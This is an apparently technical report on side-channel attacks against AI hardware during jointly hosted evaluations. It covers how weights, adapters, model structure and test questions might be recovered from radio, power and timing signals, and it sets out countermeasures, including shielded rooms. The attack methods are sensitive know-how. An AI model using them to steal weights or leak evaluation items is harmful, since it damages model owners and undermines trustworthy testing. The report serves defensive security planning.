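Recovering the trillion weights would still take 560 years with a million chips. Recovering the adapter, a small set of added weights described below, would take about seven months with 10,000 chips, which a rich state could afford.

A model owner should not rely on the 560-year figure, because it depends on the method. If an observer could pick out a single multiplication inside a tensor core, the unknown constant would disappear, leaving only 5,106 guesses per weight. One chip could then test every candidate for a trillion weights in about two months.

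Kraken suggests that an attack on a language model would have to work this way. Choosing a token sets all the numbers in its embedding at once, so the observer cannot change one input while holding the other seven fixed. But it is unclear how a tensor core adds up its products internally, and nobody appears to have isolated a single multiplication from a distance.

A smarter search can also cut the number of guesses. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered an exact 32-bit weight from a microcontroller. Such a weight has about 4.3 billion possible values. They first used only the leading bits of each number to find promising regions, then added more bits to tell close neighbours apart. The attack succeeded 99% of the time with 171 traces and always with 263 or more.

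The attack also took 50,000 practice traces, recorded with known weights on the same board. It targeted a single first-layer weight on a 7 MHz chip that did floating-point arithmetic slowly in software. An AI rack is a much harder target, but a host could practise in the same way on an identical machine.

### Adapters on a public model

Many developers start from a public model and change only a small part of it. A common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. One matrix in a language model might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million weights. An adapter can adjust it with two thin matrices, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which hold 65,536 weights in total. Ten million adapter weights would be enough to adjust about 150 matrices of the original size.

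Horvath and colleagues single out this case because the observer has much less to recover. The observer can also get the structure, the embedding table and the original weights from the public model. A test owner could therefore calculate the first layer's inputs exactly and estimate the later layers' inputs well.

If, for example, a ministry fine-tunes a public model with an adapter on secret material about cyberattacks and then submits it for testing, the adapter may hold most of what is secret about the model. Kraken did not recover an adapter, though, and its far-field targets were ordinary Llama weights. Owners can also merge an adapter into the original matrices before running the model. The GPU then never handles the adapter's weights separately, and an observer has to work back from the merged weights.

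### Depth, rounding and noise

Recovering a few weights in the first layer falls far short of recovering a whole model. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, November 2026) tested how far the method could go. Three members of the team had worked on both BarraCUDA and Kraken.

One simulation assumed an ideal observer that reads the exact number of flipped bits, without noise. Such an observer needs fewer than ten traces to recover a key for AES, a standard encryption method. For an image model with only eight layers, 150,000 traces were not enough to recover every weight exactly.

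Rounding is one cause. In 16-bit floating point, the numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.008 apart, so 8 + 0.002 and 8 + 0.003 both round to 8. Once the running total is large, neighbouring candidates for a weight often produce the same total and therefore the same bit flips. This happened for nearly every input late in long sums.

Weights in deeper layers are harder to recover for a different reason. An image classifier gradually discards detail, so the values in its later layers vary less from one input to the next, and correlation analysis relies on that variation to distinguish between candidate weights.

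A thief may be content with an approximate copy, and this takes far fewer traces:

| Image model | Layers | Weights | Noise-free traces for a copy as accurate as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional model | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | More than 200,000 |

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 are similar in size, but the attempt on ResNet-18 failed, so depth seems to matter more than the number of weights. Within VGG-11, the second layer took 500 traces, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers. The attempt on ResNet-18 already cost more than $5,000 in computing.

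Noise makes weights harder to recover. Qaiss and colleagues estimated the noise in BarraCUDA's recordings by adjusting their simulation until it gave similar results. BarraCUDA had used a model with random weights, and to match it they assumed that the observer knew all the earlier weights when guessing each new one. They then simulated a trained model at the same noise level and let early mistakes affect later guesses. With 12.24 million traces, the simulated attack got 33.9% of the first layer's weights and 1.74% of the second layer's exactly right. That noise level is for a probe next to the chip, and an antenna in the next room would pick up much more noise.

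### How much weight to give the sceptics

Qaiss and colleagues conclude that their methods are unlikely to scale to large language models, and that better equipment and more traces will probably not be enough without new kinds of attack. Their conclusion is the strongest evidence that a frontier model's weights are safe from a distant host.

However, some of the obstacles Qaiss and colleagues faced may be smaller on a modern GPU. Their simulation kept running totals in 16 bits, while the tensor cores in Kraken's language-model experiment kept them in 32, which loses much less to rounding. Qaiss and colleagues also used only one moment per trace for each weight, whereas Kraken improved its results a lot by combining several. Qaiss and colleagues did not test language models or integer weights.

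The attacks have also improved quickly. BarraCUDA used an average of 300,000 traces, and a little over two years later Kraken used about 10,000 for its example weight on the same type of board. Over the same period, the team went from using a probe beside the chip to using an antenna a metre away.

Most of that progress came from probes that joint custody keeps out. The far-field result is the relevant one for a host, and it still falls well short of recovering even one layer. But a host could keep recordings until better methods exist, so the model owner has to consider how attacks might improve while the weights remain valuable. For a frontier model that may be only a few years, because newer models soon overtake it.

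### What might leak without the full weights

**Structure.** ModelSpy showed that radio signals can reveal a model's layers through a wall. Power readings taken at the chip can also reveal the layers. *AI Attacks AI*, by Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay, recovered the number of layers, their types and the size of their filters with more than 95% accuracy. The target was LeNet, a small image model, running on NVIDIA's open-source accelerator design. The attack worked even though the accelerator processed eight filters in parallel and Linux ran in the background.

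Developers often store weights in 8 bits or fewer to save memory. A common method scales each block of weights so that the largest one is at the end of the available range. Horvath and colleagues point out that an observer who knows the method therefore knows something about each block before taking any measurements. Using fewer bits also leaves fewer possible values to guess for each weight.

Coarse statistics about the weights might leak too. Multiplying by zero tends to flip fewer bits, so a layer with many zero weights may draw slightly less power. A rival would learn little from this beyond how much the owner had compressed the model.

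A few complete layers would be more useful. Qaiss and colleagues kept the early layers that their simulated attack had recovered, reset the rest and retrained the model. The more layers they kept, the less training data they needed to match the original's accuracy. The observer can also tell where to stop, because the best guess no longer stands out from the others once the attack begins to fail. These were small image models, however, and a rival that recovered two layers of a frontier language model would still have to train nearly all of it.

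### Changing the computation to protect the weights

Masking splits each weight w into two random-looking parts, r and w − r, with a new random r for every run. The chip multiplies both parts by the input and adds the results:

rx + (w − r)x = wx

Neither part alone reveals anything about w. An observer can still combine the leaks from both parts. Cryptographers first developed attacks like Kraken's combined one to do this, but it takes many more traces in a noisy setting. Some steps in a neural network, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, are also harder to split than multiplication.

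The published designs that protect against this leakage are for small FPGAs. *MaskedNet* (2019) describes the first, which partly masked a simple network and raised the time for one answer from 3,192 clock cycles to 7,248. *BoMaNet* (2020) masked the whole network with only 3.5% more delay, but the circuit took up 5.9 times the area. One version of a later design, in *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (2021), needed 5.4 times the logic and 6.8 times the storage cells. Another approach, listed in *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (2023), added 64% to the area and used 5.5 times the energy.

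Nobody appears to have built a masked version of a large AI accelerator. A model owner could try masking in software on ordinary GPUs, but that would at least double the multiplications, and a model with a trillion weights would need a trillion fresh random numbers for every run. Mohammadi and colleagues say that side-channel researchers have largely not studied transformers.

The chip can also shuffle its multiplications, doing them in a random order. If it shuffles 64 of them, a given weight comes up at the expected moment in only one run out of 64 on average. In the ideal case this cuts the correlation 64-fold, so the observer needs about 4,000 times as many traces. If the observer adds up the readings from all 64 moments, they need only about 64 times as many. Shuffling added almost no overhead on the FPGA that already had masking, but GPUs get their speed from a fixed, tightly planned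 order, and BarraCUDA warns that masking and shuffling both slow the work down.

A model owner could do a coarser kind of shuffling in software by reordering the units inside a layer, together with the matching weights in the next layer. This leaves the model's answers the same apart from tiny rounding differences. The owner could load a freshly reordered copy before each round of tests, so that the host could not simply add up its recordings from different rounds. This method is untested on large GPUs.

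Large batches give the host far fewer traces. An evaluation of 1,000 questions with 1,000-token answers takes a million passes if the model writes one answer at a time, but only 4,000 if it writes 250 at a time. Each trace is also somewhat harder to use. In BarraCUDA, going from one input to a batch of 16 raised the number of traces needed from 300,000 to 500,000. But in a large batch, each weight is applied to many inputs in the same pass, and a test owner that knows all the inputs could combine them as Kraken does. Large batches also make the model's structure easier to infer.

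Kraken's far-field attack relied on repeated inputs, which the two sides could limit with almost no burden on the evaluation. They could agree to run each question through the model only once and to cap the total number of questions. The cap matters more than the ban on repeats, because the same words recur across different questions. In the first layer of a model like Llama, a common word produces the same numbers wherever it appears, so a long evaluation repeats the same multiplications many times.

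Metal shielding may make these measures unnecessary against an observer outside the guarded area by keeping the radio signals from getting that far. Horvath and colleagues expect it to stop the far-field leak without masking or shuffling.

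## Whether leakage could reveal the test questions and answers

Researchers have recovered words from a language model running on a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, by measuring the computer's emanations with a probe placed right against it. No comparable result seems to exist for a server GPU, let alone for a rack behind a wall. But test items are far smaller than weights, and an observer may not need to read them, because the lengths of a question and its answer can be enough to identify the question.

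### What the model owner can prepare at home

The model owner poses the greatest threat to the questions because it has the model, and the threat is greater still when it is also the host. It can buy the hardware both sides agreed on, run its own questions through the model, and record the radio signals and power use that each one produces. Because it knows what the model was reading and writing at each moment, it can label these recordings and train software to recognise words or questions in new ones. Security researchers call this profiling. The published experiments all attacked single devices, so applying profiling to a jointly guarded evaluation is an inference. A neutral host doesn't have the model, but it could give its recordings to the model owner.

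Profiling works only if a recording from one machine resembles a recording from another. Maia and colleagues trained their software on one NVIDIA GTX 1080 and tested it on a second GTX 1080 in a different computer, and the software's accuracy hardly changed. When they trained it only on other types of card, accuracy ranged from 61% for the oldest card to 94% for a card closely related to some in the training data.

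They were looking for a model's structure, which produces large, slow changes in the signal. Finer details vary more between machines. In *s-MDM*, Sayadi, van Dijk and Jin (2026) tried to recover encryption keys from a microcontroller board after practising on others of the same make. Practising on one board was not enough, but they succeeded with 586 traces after practising on two and with 109 after practising on three. When the target board had a different layout and they measured it differently, practising on three boards gave results worse than random guessing. A large AI company could practise on hundreds of identical servers, but it would also have to reproduce the site's wiring and the receiver's position.

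### Words recovered from a Raspberry Pi

In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.2 1B, the public language model that Kraken also targeted, on a Raspberry Pi 5. They fixed a small magnetic probe to the underside of the board, opposite the processor. They told the model to say "hello" followed by one of 50 words, mostly about health or privacy, and collected 2,415 traces for each word.

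They recorded the last step in generating the word, when the model turns its hidden state into a choice of token. The hidden state is a list of numbers that sums up the text so far, 2,048 of them in this model. The model multiplies it by a table that has one row for each of the 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary:

z = Wh

Here h is the hidden state, W is the table and z holds a score for every token. The higher a token's score, the more likely the model is to write it next. This step took 22.5 milliseconds on the Raspberry Pi, and the emanations during that time depended on the numbers in h.

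Alhalawani and colleagues turned each trace into a picture showing how its frequencies changed over time, then trained an image-recognition network to name the word. The network was right for 97.2% of held-out traces, compared with 2% for random guessing. Networks given the raw traces instead never reached 7%.

Ordinary text contains far more than 50 different words, so the team also trained a network to estimate the hidden state itself. Multiplying the estimate by W gives a score for every token, including tokens the network has never practised on. Anyone can download W for Llama, and the owner of a secret model has its own. This method needs more practice recordings than choosing from a list:

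| Practice traces per word | Correct, choosing among 50 words | Correct, choosing among all 128,256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.1% | 0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 0% |
| 500 | 93.8% | 64.6% |
| 1,000 | 96.4% | 89.9% |
| 2,000 | 97.2% | 94.3% |

Both columns cover only the 50 words used in training. The team also tested 25 words that were not in the training set, and at first the right token had a median rank of 1,327. Hidden states for different words are very similar, and the network had mostly learned what they share. Subtracting the average hidden state improved the median rank to 443, and training the network to score the right token above the rest of the vocabulary improved it to 54. The right token was then among the top 100 in 67% of cases, but never among the top five. The top candidates were often related words, such as "doctor" and "patient" for "clinic".

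Finally, the team tried to recover the prompt. A hidden state depends on all the text before it, so they trained a second network to turn hidden states back into text. The training needed no measurements, because they could run about 2.7 million prompts through the public model and save the hidden states. A model owner could do the same with its own model. Given hidden states estimated from 1,024 traces, the network produced prompts close in meaning to the originals, with an average similarity of 0.82 on a scale where 1 is identical. It got the keyword exactly right 88.7% of the time.

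This result is less impressive than it sounds because each test prompt asked the model to say "hello" and one keyword, and the team took the hidden state just as the model was about to write that keyword. Recovering the keyword was therefore almost the same task as before. The experiment did not test whether one hidden state would reveal a 200-token chemistry question, which contains much more information.

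### From the Raspberry Pi to a rack

The Raspberry Pi experiment had several advantages that a host would lack:

- The probe was against the board.
- The Pi handled one prompt at a time, with its processor fixed at a fairly slow 1,500 MHz.
- The Pi sent out a pulse that marked the start of the step, so all the traces lined up.
- The practice and test traces came from one set of recordings of the same setup.

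The biggest difference between the Pi and a server GPU may be speed. The oscilloscope took about 11 million readings while the Pi chose one word, and a server GPU could probably do the same step more than a hundred times faster. In a batch of 64 questions, the GPU would also process 64 hidden states together, and their signals would mix with each other and with those of the other GPUs in the rack. Alhalawani and colleagues did not test GPUs, but they expect the higher clock speeds and parallel work to make the attack harder.

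Some information about the input reaches the far field. Horvath and colleagues found that their GPU's radio signal differed between runs with a fixed input and runs with random inputs. They used 50,000 traces and filled each batch with 32 copies of the same input, so the result is evidence of a leak but doesn't provide a way to read text.

Leakage also reveals more about the text a language model generates than about the text it reads. The model generates one token at a time, so an observer gets a separate stretch of signal for each token. It reads the tokens of a question all together or in large chunks, so their signals overlap. But a model that reasons before it answers often repeats parts of the question, which exposes those parts one token at a time.

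The expected answers can be safer than the test questions because the model under test never needs to see them, and an ordinary processor in the guarded area can often mark the model's responses. If a second AI model does the marking, the expected answers pass through a GPU too. A leaked response would also reveal the expected answer if the response was correct.

### Private facts in power readings

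Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, looked for private information in power use instead of radio signals. They studied newer language models that compress part of the earlier text into a fixed-size block of numbers called the recurrent state. The model updates this block with each token and keeps using it, so something said early in a conversation can affect the computation much later.

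In one experiment, they took recurrent states from a small Qwen model that had read about invented people. Each person had one of four private conditions and one of four secret words. A test board designed for side-channel research then carried out a single operation from the model, reading the state, while the team measured the board's power. They trained their software on some of the people and tested it on 64 others:

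| Secret | Correct, out of 64 | Correct without the comparison recordings | Control | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | 51 | 47 | 11 | 16 |
| Secret word | 49 | 48 | 25 | 16 |
| Both | 40 | 36 | 5 | 4 |

The best results came from subtracting a recording of the same operation with a public state in place of the private one. An observer at a shared site would not have these comparison recordings, so the middle column is more relevant. The control, which used only the comparison recordings, did fairly well on the secret word because some of the other numbers in the operation still came from the private text. When Fu and colleagues made those numbers the same for everyone, the control fell to 15 and the attack still got 42.

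The board performed the same steps in the same order for every person, so a fixed schedule of operations does not stop this kind of leak. But the board ran at only 10 MHz, did nothing else, and repeated the work enough times for the team to make about 12,800 recordings per person.

Their other experiment is closer to an AI site because it used an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU, and measured the power of the whole device. Operators can divide an A100 into partitions for different customers. A Granite model ran in one partition, and a program outside it read the GPU's built-in power sensor 50 times a second, much as Energon did. Granite is a mixture-of-experts model, so the private text it had already processed influenced which groups of weights, called experts, it used for later words.

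The team made the model process the same eight public words many times, in batches containing one private conversation and 15 copies of a reference conversation. If the private conversation used experts that the reference did not, the batch took longer and the power dropped later. Software estimated the age of the private text's author from these delays. For 60 authors in a synthetic collection, it was wrong by 7.78 years on average, compared with 11.33 years for always guessing the median age. In a more realistic version, where the service kept the complete record of each conversation, the error was 9.64 years.

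These are rough guesses, and the first version took 320 seconds of measurement per author. An observer would not have the same opportunity if the test never followed its questions with repeated public text. Still, the content of a private text measurably changed the power draw of an entire data-centre GPU, which the earlier results on model structure had not shown.

On small devices, power consumption can also reveal whether an item was in a model's training data. Sanjaya and Mishra (2026) showed this on two microcontrollers in *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning*. Their attack scored up to 0.907, where guessing would score 0.5.

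### Reading a question, recognising it or learning its subject

Reading an unseen question is the most damaging attack and the hardest to carry out. The Raspberry Pi attack narrowed each unfamiliar word to about 100 candidates in two-thirds of cases. A language model could help find a combination of candidates that makes sense, but in the other third of cases the right word would not be among them, and technical questions depend on exact terms and numbers.

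Picking a question from a list of 1,000 candidates takes about 10 bits of information, far less than the roughly 3,400 needed to spell out a 200-token question. The list might come from public tests, an earlier leak or the model owner's own guesses about what a rival would ask. The owner would run each candidate on its own premises and compare the recordings with those from the evaluation. *MoEcho* (2025) describes a related attack on mixture-of-experts models that uses each expert's workload to identify which of 116 illnesses a prompt mentions. Such attacks are easier when the attacker knows the usual wording of the prompts, and evaluations often use the same template for every question.

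*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) shows how models behave after training on public test questions. One recent model, asked to solve a problem from a programming test called HumanEval, solved it and then wrote out the next problems in the test, in order. Another reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval's questions with their reference answers. Trask and colleagues cite research finding that leaked questions inflate the scores of larger models more than those of smaller ones.

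An observer with no list might still learn the subject of a test. Alhalawani and colleagues' 50-word classifier gave higher confidence scores to unfamiliar medical words than to random ones, so the scores alone hinted at a medical subject. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) recorded the encrypted network traffic of 28 commercial models and trained software to pick out questions about the legality of money laundering. The software scored above 98% for 17 of the models, compared with about 50% for guessing. Most of that accuracy came from the sizes of the data packets, which a jointly guarded site would not send out. Packet timing is a better comparison because radio and power signals also show when a model is working, and timing alone gave an average score of only about 71%.

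The length of a prompt or answer is easier to learn than its subject, since a GPU's power use differs between reading and writing. Horvath and colleagues could use radio signals to count the tokens a model generated, even with 32 questions in a batch. Two other studies relied on timing, using software on a shared machine rather than emanations. *PAGE404* (2026) describes estimating the lengths of both the prompt and the answer when a model handles one prompt at a time. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, measured how long a model spent writing and could rank its answers by length almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99.

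Song and colleagues could also tell refusals from answers with up to 95.5% accuracy when the model kept its refusals short. The whole attack worked on only about two-thirds of new runs, mostly because their software sometimes failed to separate one answer from the next. In a test about dangerous subjects, the host could infer from a series of very short answers that the model was refusing, before either side had agreed to release the result.

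### How two lengths can pick out one question

Suppose the model owner has a list of 1,000 suspected questions and the site runs one question at a time. The questions are 101 to 600 tokens long and the answers 201 to 4,200. Within each range, all lengths are equally common, and a question's length is unrelated to the length of its answer. The owner has already run every question on its own hardware with the same settings, so it knows how long each answer should be.

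At the site, the owner measures a question of about 340 tokens, give or take 5, and an answer of about 1,250 tokens, give or take 20. The question's length could be any of 11 values out of 500, and the answer's any of 41 out of 4,000. The average number of wrong questions that fit both is

999 × (11/500) × (41/4,000) ≈ 0.2

So there is about an 80% chance that only the right question fits. Neither length would be enough alone:

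| What the owner measures | Wrong questions that also fit, on average |
|---|---|
| Question length, to within 5 tokens | 22 |
| Answer length, to within 20 tokens | 10 |
| Both | 0.2 |
| Both, with errors five times as large | 5 |

An electricity meter could measure the length of the answer, but probably not of the question. If the model writes 50 tokens a second, 20 tokens take 0.4 seconds, which is long enough for a meter taking ten readings a second to register. A GPU may read 10,000 tokens a second, so five tokens of the question take half a millisecond. Measuring the question's length to within five tokens would require a faster instrument, such as a radio receiver that samples as often as the one used in ModelSpy.

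If the owner knows the order of the questions but not a question's length, it can use the lengths of two consecutive answers instead. When a public test is run in its published order, the owner can search for two neighbouring questions whose answers have those lengths. On average, only 0.1 wrong pairs would fit.

Questions in real tests are harder to identify than those in this example because they tend to have similar lengths. Models also often choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get answers of different lengths. If the answer could be up to 250 tokens longer or shorter than expected, about three wrong questions would also fit. The owner would then have only a shortlist, which it could narrow down using other features of the signal.

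### Changing the test procedure

The two sides can make questions harder to read or recognise by changing how they run the test, but each change takes computing time, takes expert time or makes the test less accurate.

**Running each item once** keeps an observer from averaging several traces of the same question, but it also makes rare behaviour easy to miss. If a model gives a dangerous answer in 1% of attempts, a single run has a 99% chance of missing it, while 100 runs have a 37% chance. Instead of repeating a question, the test owner could write several different questions about the same danger, but this takes more expert time.

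**Padding** makes questions or answers the same length. To pad an answer, the model keeps generating tokens after it has finished, and the site throws the extra ones away. For the 1,000 questions above, the cost depends on how many different lengths remain:

| Padding for answers | Extra tokens to generate | Questions sharing each answer length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | Often none |
| Up to 1,200, 2,200, 3,200 or 4,200 tokens | 23% | About 250 |
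| All up to 4,200 tokens | 91% | 1,000 |

Padding questions takes less time than padding answers, because models read much faster than they write. The software has to make the model process the filler without letting it affect the answers. Padding by random amounts is less effective than padding to fixed lengths. When McDonald and Bar Or tested random padding on network traffic, the score for recognising the topic fell only from 97.5% to 92.9%.

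Some services also generate text faster by guessing several tokens ahead, which makes predictable passages faster than difficult ones. The two sides can turn this off, but the test will then take longer.

**Mixing items in batches** blurs their signals together and saves money. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-PowerTrace* that running 256 questions at once instead of one used 17 to 72 times less energy per token written. The batch should contain questions of different lengths and subjects, and the site should replace each question as soon as it finishes. If all the questions start together and have answers of similar length, the power rises and falls with each batch and reveals roughly how long the answers are. Batching can slightly change a model's answers, because the GPU may round its sums differently. It also makes the model's structure easier to detect, so the model owner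 may want smaller batches when someone else is the host.

**Decoys** are extra questions that do not count towards the result. If half the questions are decoys, an observer that recognises a question cannot tell whether it counts, but the test takes twice as much computing. Decoys have to resemble the real questions in length, subject and difficulty. Old questions from earlier tests are the easiest source, though the model owner may know that they are old. Decoys on other subjects can instead hide what the test is about. In McDonald and Bar Or's experiments, dummy packets doubled or tripled the network traffic but lowered the attack's score only from 98.1% to 93.3% for one of the most resistant models, so a few decoys are unlikely to be enough.

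**Shuffling the order** of the questions takes almost no effort and defeats the attack on neighbouring questions. The site should choose a new random order inside the guarded area for each test. The steps of a multi-step task have to stay together, and their pattern of lengths may be easier to recognise than that of a single question.

**Retiring test questions after use** makes a leak less useful for training later models. It would be sensible even if the hardware leaked nothing, because scores also reveal information about the questions. By 2024, the organisers of the ARC Prize, an AI reasoning competition, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). Developers can use such scores to adjust a model to tasks they have never seen.

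Retiring questions after each test is probably the most expensive measure, since experts have to write new ones every time. Scores from different tests are also hard to compare unless the test owner knows that the questions are equally difficult. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) recommends sealing a fresh set of tasks in advance and publishing a digital fingerprint of the encrypted file. At a shared site, this would let the model owner check that nobody had swapped the questions after seeing the model. But retiring a leaked question does not conceal what it has already revealed about its author's knowledge. The test owner could keep its most revealing questions out of the shared site, but the test would then be less thorough.

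## Shielded rooms and filtered power

Changes to the test procedure make leaked signals harder to interpret, while a metal room can keep most of them from reaching the host. A good room cuts the power of radio waves about ten-billion-fold, whatever the machines are computing, and filters on the power feed can weaken fast signals in the cables nearly as much. Slow changes in the site's electricity use are harder to hide, because a filter that blocked them would also block the electricity. Hiding them requires stored energy or equipment that deliberately wastes energy.

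### How metal stops a radio wave

When a radio wave hits a metal sheet, most of it bounces off. The rest drives currents in the metal, which turn the wave's energy into heat, so the wave gets weaker as it goes deeper. The skin depth is the distance over which its field falls to 37% of its former strength:

δ = √(ρ / (πfμ))

Here ρ is the metal's electrical resistivity, f is the frequency, and μ is the permeability, a measure of how strongly the metal responds to a magnetic field. Each skin depth of metal weakens the field by about 8.7 decibels.

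Mild steel has a resistivity of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ ohm-metres. At low frequencies its permeability is perhaps 200 times that of air, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ in standard units, which gives a skin depth at 60 Hz of

δ = √(1.5 × 10⁻⁷ / (π × 60 × 2.5 × 10⁻⁴)) ≈ 1.8 mm

At 800 MHz the permeability is close to that of air, 1.26 × 10⁻⁶, and the skin depth is only

δ = √(1.5 × 10⁻⁷ / (π × 8 × 10⁸ × 1.26 × 10⁻⁶)) ≈ 0.007 mm

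*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a blog post from the US research institute MIRI, gives the same figure for 800 MHz. A sheet 1 mm thick is therefore more than 140 skin depths thick and in theory absorbs over 1,200 decibels. At 60 Hz, the same sheet is about half a skin depth thick and absorbs 5 decibels.

Reflection widens the gap because it increases with the electrical mismatch between the wave and the metal. At 800 MHz the mismatch is large, and reflection weakens the signal by about another 70 decibels. One metre from a power cable, the 60 Hz field is almost purely magnetic and fairly well matched to steel, so reflection adds almost no shielding and more than half of the field's strength gets through the wall.

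The main US standard for rooms that contain emanations is NSA's *National Security Agency Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994), usually known by its number, 94-106. A guide from a company that makes shielded doors, Krieger Specialty Products' *Radio Frequency Interference (RFI) Shielding Principles* (2015), lists the shielding it requires. The first four rows below are for magnetic fields and the last is for radio waves:

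| Frequency | Skin depth in steel | Absorbed by a 1 mm sheet | Required by NSA 94-106 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 Hz | 1.8 mm | 5 dB | Nothing |
| 1,000 Hz | 0.44 mm | 20 dB | 20 dB |
| 10,000 Hz | 0.14 mm | 63 dB | 56 dB |
| 100,000 Hz | 0.04 mm | 200 dB | 90 dB |
| 800 MHz | 0.007 mm | Over 1,200 dB | 100 dB |

Up to about 10,000 Hz, the requirement is close to what thin steel can absorb. Above that, steel absorbs far more than NSA requires.

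A host could hold a coil against the wall and measure the 60 Hz field that gets through, which varies with the current in the cables. This probably matters little, because the field fades quickly with distance and the host's electricity meter gives the same information more accurately.

### Why real rooms stop at about 100 decibels

Radio waves get out of a steel room through its gaps. A narrow slot in a metal sheet works like an antenna, and a common estimate of the shielding that remains is

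SE = 20 log₁₀(λ / 2L)

where λ is the wavelength and L is the length of the slot. At 5 GHz, a frequency at which ModelSpy picked up graphics cards, the wavelength is 60 mm. A 3 mm slot leaves about 20 decibels of shielding, however thick the steel is, and a 30 mm slot leaves none. The width of the slot matters much less than its length, so a strip of paint under a door seal can do as much damage as a visible hole.

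NSA has the contractor test around the whole door frame, the air ducts, the filters and every joint within reach. The lowest reading is the room's result. The room must also keep its shielding for at least five years without anyone retightening the bolts.

New rooms typically provide more than 50 decibels of shielding if built from metal foil, more than 100 if built from bolted panels and more than 120 if built from welded steel, according to Krieger Specialty Products. All three get worse with age, and later building work can ruin them. The US Navy construction guide *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures, Welded Type* (NAVFAC, 2011) sets a default of 100 decibels from 50 MHz to 10 GHz, with the ventilation running and the power filters carrying current. NAVFAC also warn that the steel may need to be thicker than the shielding requires, because welding can warp or burn through thin sheets.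 The guide covers rooms of up to about 50 square metres, which should be enough for eight racks but not for a large data hall. A larger shield may need joints that let the metal expand as it warms up, and these joints can also leak.

Many secure government rooms have much weaker radio shielding. US intelligence agencies build theirs to a standard called ICD 705, which covers walls, locks, alarms and sound but sets no figure for blocking radio waves. The standard often relies instead on the distance between the room and the edge of the site, according to In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*. The follow-up article, *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2*, compares measurements from a room built to NSA 94-106 with those from a room that had ICD 705 walls plus several extras, including radio-tight doors, power filters and treated pipe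 openings. At similar frequencies, the second room blocked at least 55 decibels less on average, and up to 80 less in places. It was measured before the last layer of drywall went up, which would probably have weakened the shielding further.

Windows caused some of the leakage, and so did the way the walls are built. Builders put a layer of foil between two boards and then drive screws through it. Plumbers and electricians may add hundreds of threaded rods through a shielded ceiling. Thicker foil does not help, because the screws and rods go through that too.

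Distance offers little protection at a shared site, where the host may control the next room. NSTISSC's *Red/Black Installation Guidance* (1995), a US guide to installing sensitive equipment, is based on the inspectable space, the area around the equipment where spying is impractical or where someone has the legal authority to find and remove a threat. NSTISSC warn that extra precautions may be necessary if this space extends less than 8 metres or if the facility shares a wall with somebody else. Both could easily be true of a test site in the host's building.

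Doors are a particular problem because the room also has to contain sound. According to In Compliance Magazine, no door on the market meets both the usual acoustic requirements for a secure room and NSA's requirement of 100 decibels of radio shielding. Fitting a high-security lock to a radio-tight door also usually means taking the lock apart, which voids its security rating. Builders get around this by fitting two doors, one for sound and security and one for radio. At a shared site, it would make sense to add a second radio door, with a small lobby between the two radio doors, so that guards could change shifts during a test without opening the shield.

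### Openings for air, fibre and water

A shielded room needs air, and a large hole for air would let radio waves out. The usual solution is a metal honeycomb. Each cell is a short metal tube, and a tube blocks waves that are too long to fit inside it. For a square cell of width a, the lowest frequency that fits, called the cutoff, is

f_c = c / 2a

where c is the speed of light. Below the cutoff, a wave dies away along the tube. If the tube is d deep, it takes off

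A = 27.3 × (d / a) × √(1 − (f / f_c)²) decibels

Take cells 10 mm wide and 40 mm deep. The cutoff is 15 GHz, and for a 5 GHz signal the loss is

A = 27.3 × 4 × √(1 − (5/15)²) ≈ 103 decibels

At 10 GHz, the same vent attenuates signals by only 81 decibels, so it would fail NSA's test at that frequency. Cells 50 mm deep would narrowly pass, but a designer would make them deeper still because leakage adds up across a vent's hundreds of cells. Above 15 GHz, this honeycomb provides almost no shielding.

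The honeycomb also slows the air, which is a serious problem for AI racks. A rack that draws 120 kilowatts and warms the air passing through it by 15°C needs about 6.7 cubic metres of air a second. At 2.5 metres a second, each rack needs 2.7 square metres of honeycomb to let the air in and as much again to let it out. Water carries far more heat per litre, so 2.9 litres a second is enough if the water warms by 10°C, and a pipe 5 cm across can carry it. Some parts of a liquid-cooled rack still need air, but a cooler inside the room can pass their heat to the water. The honeycomb then only has to let in fresh air for people.

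**Optical fibre** is the easiest cable to pass through the wall. Glass does not conduct, so the fibre can run through a narrow metal tube that blocks radio waves as a honeycomb cell does, and NAVFAC accept it without a filter. The cable must have no metal armour or strengthening wire, because a conductor running through the tube would let waves of any frequency escape along it.

Every copper wire that crosses the wall needs its own filter. *In Compliance Magazine* describes projects whose designers filtered all the power lines but left data cables unfiltered because those cables came up through the floor. The same mistake would be easy to make at a jointly guarded site, where both sides want cameras, door sensors and alarms inside the room. Most of these devices could use fibre instead of copper.

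Metal coolant pipes can also carry signals on their outer surface. MIRI suggest grounding them to the enclosure wall. If builders weld each pipe to the shield around its full circumference, currents on its surface flow into the shield instead of continuing outside. For metal conduits that carry cables, NAVFAC add a second barrier, a non-metallic section at least 150 mm long that starts within 50 mm of the shield. A plastic section in a coolant pipe should have a similar effect.

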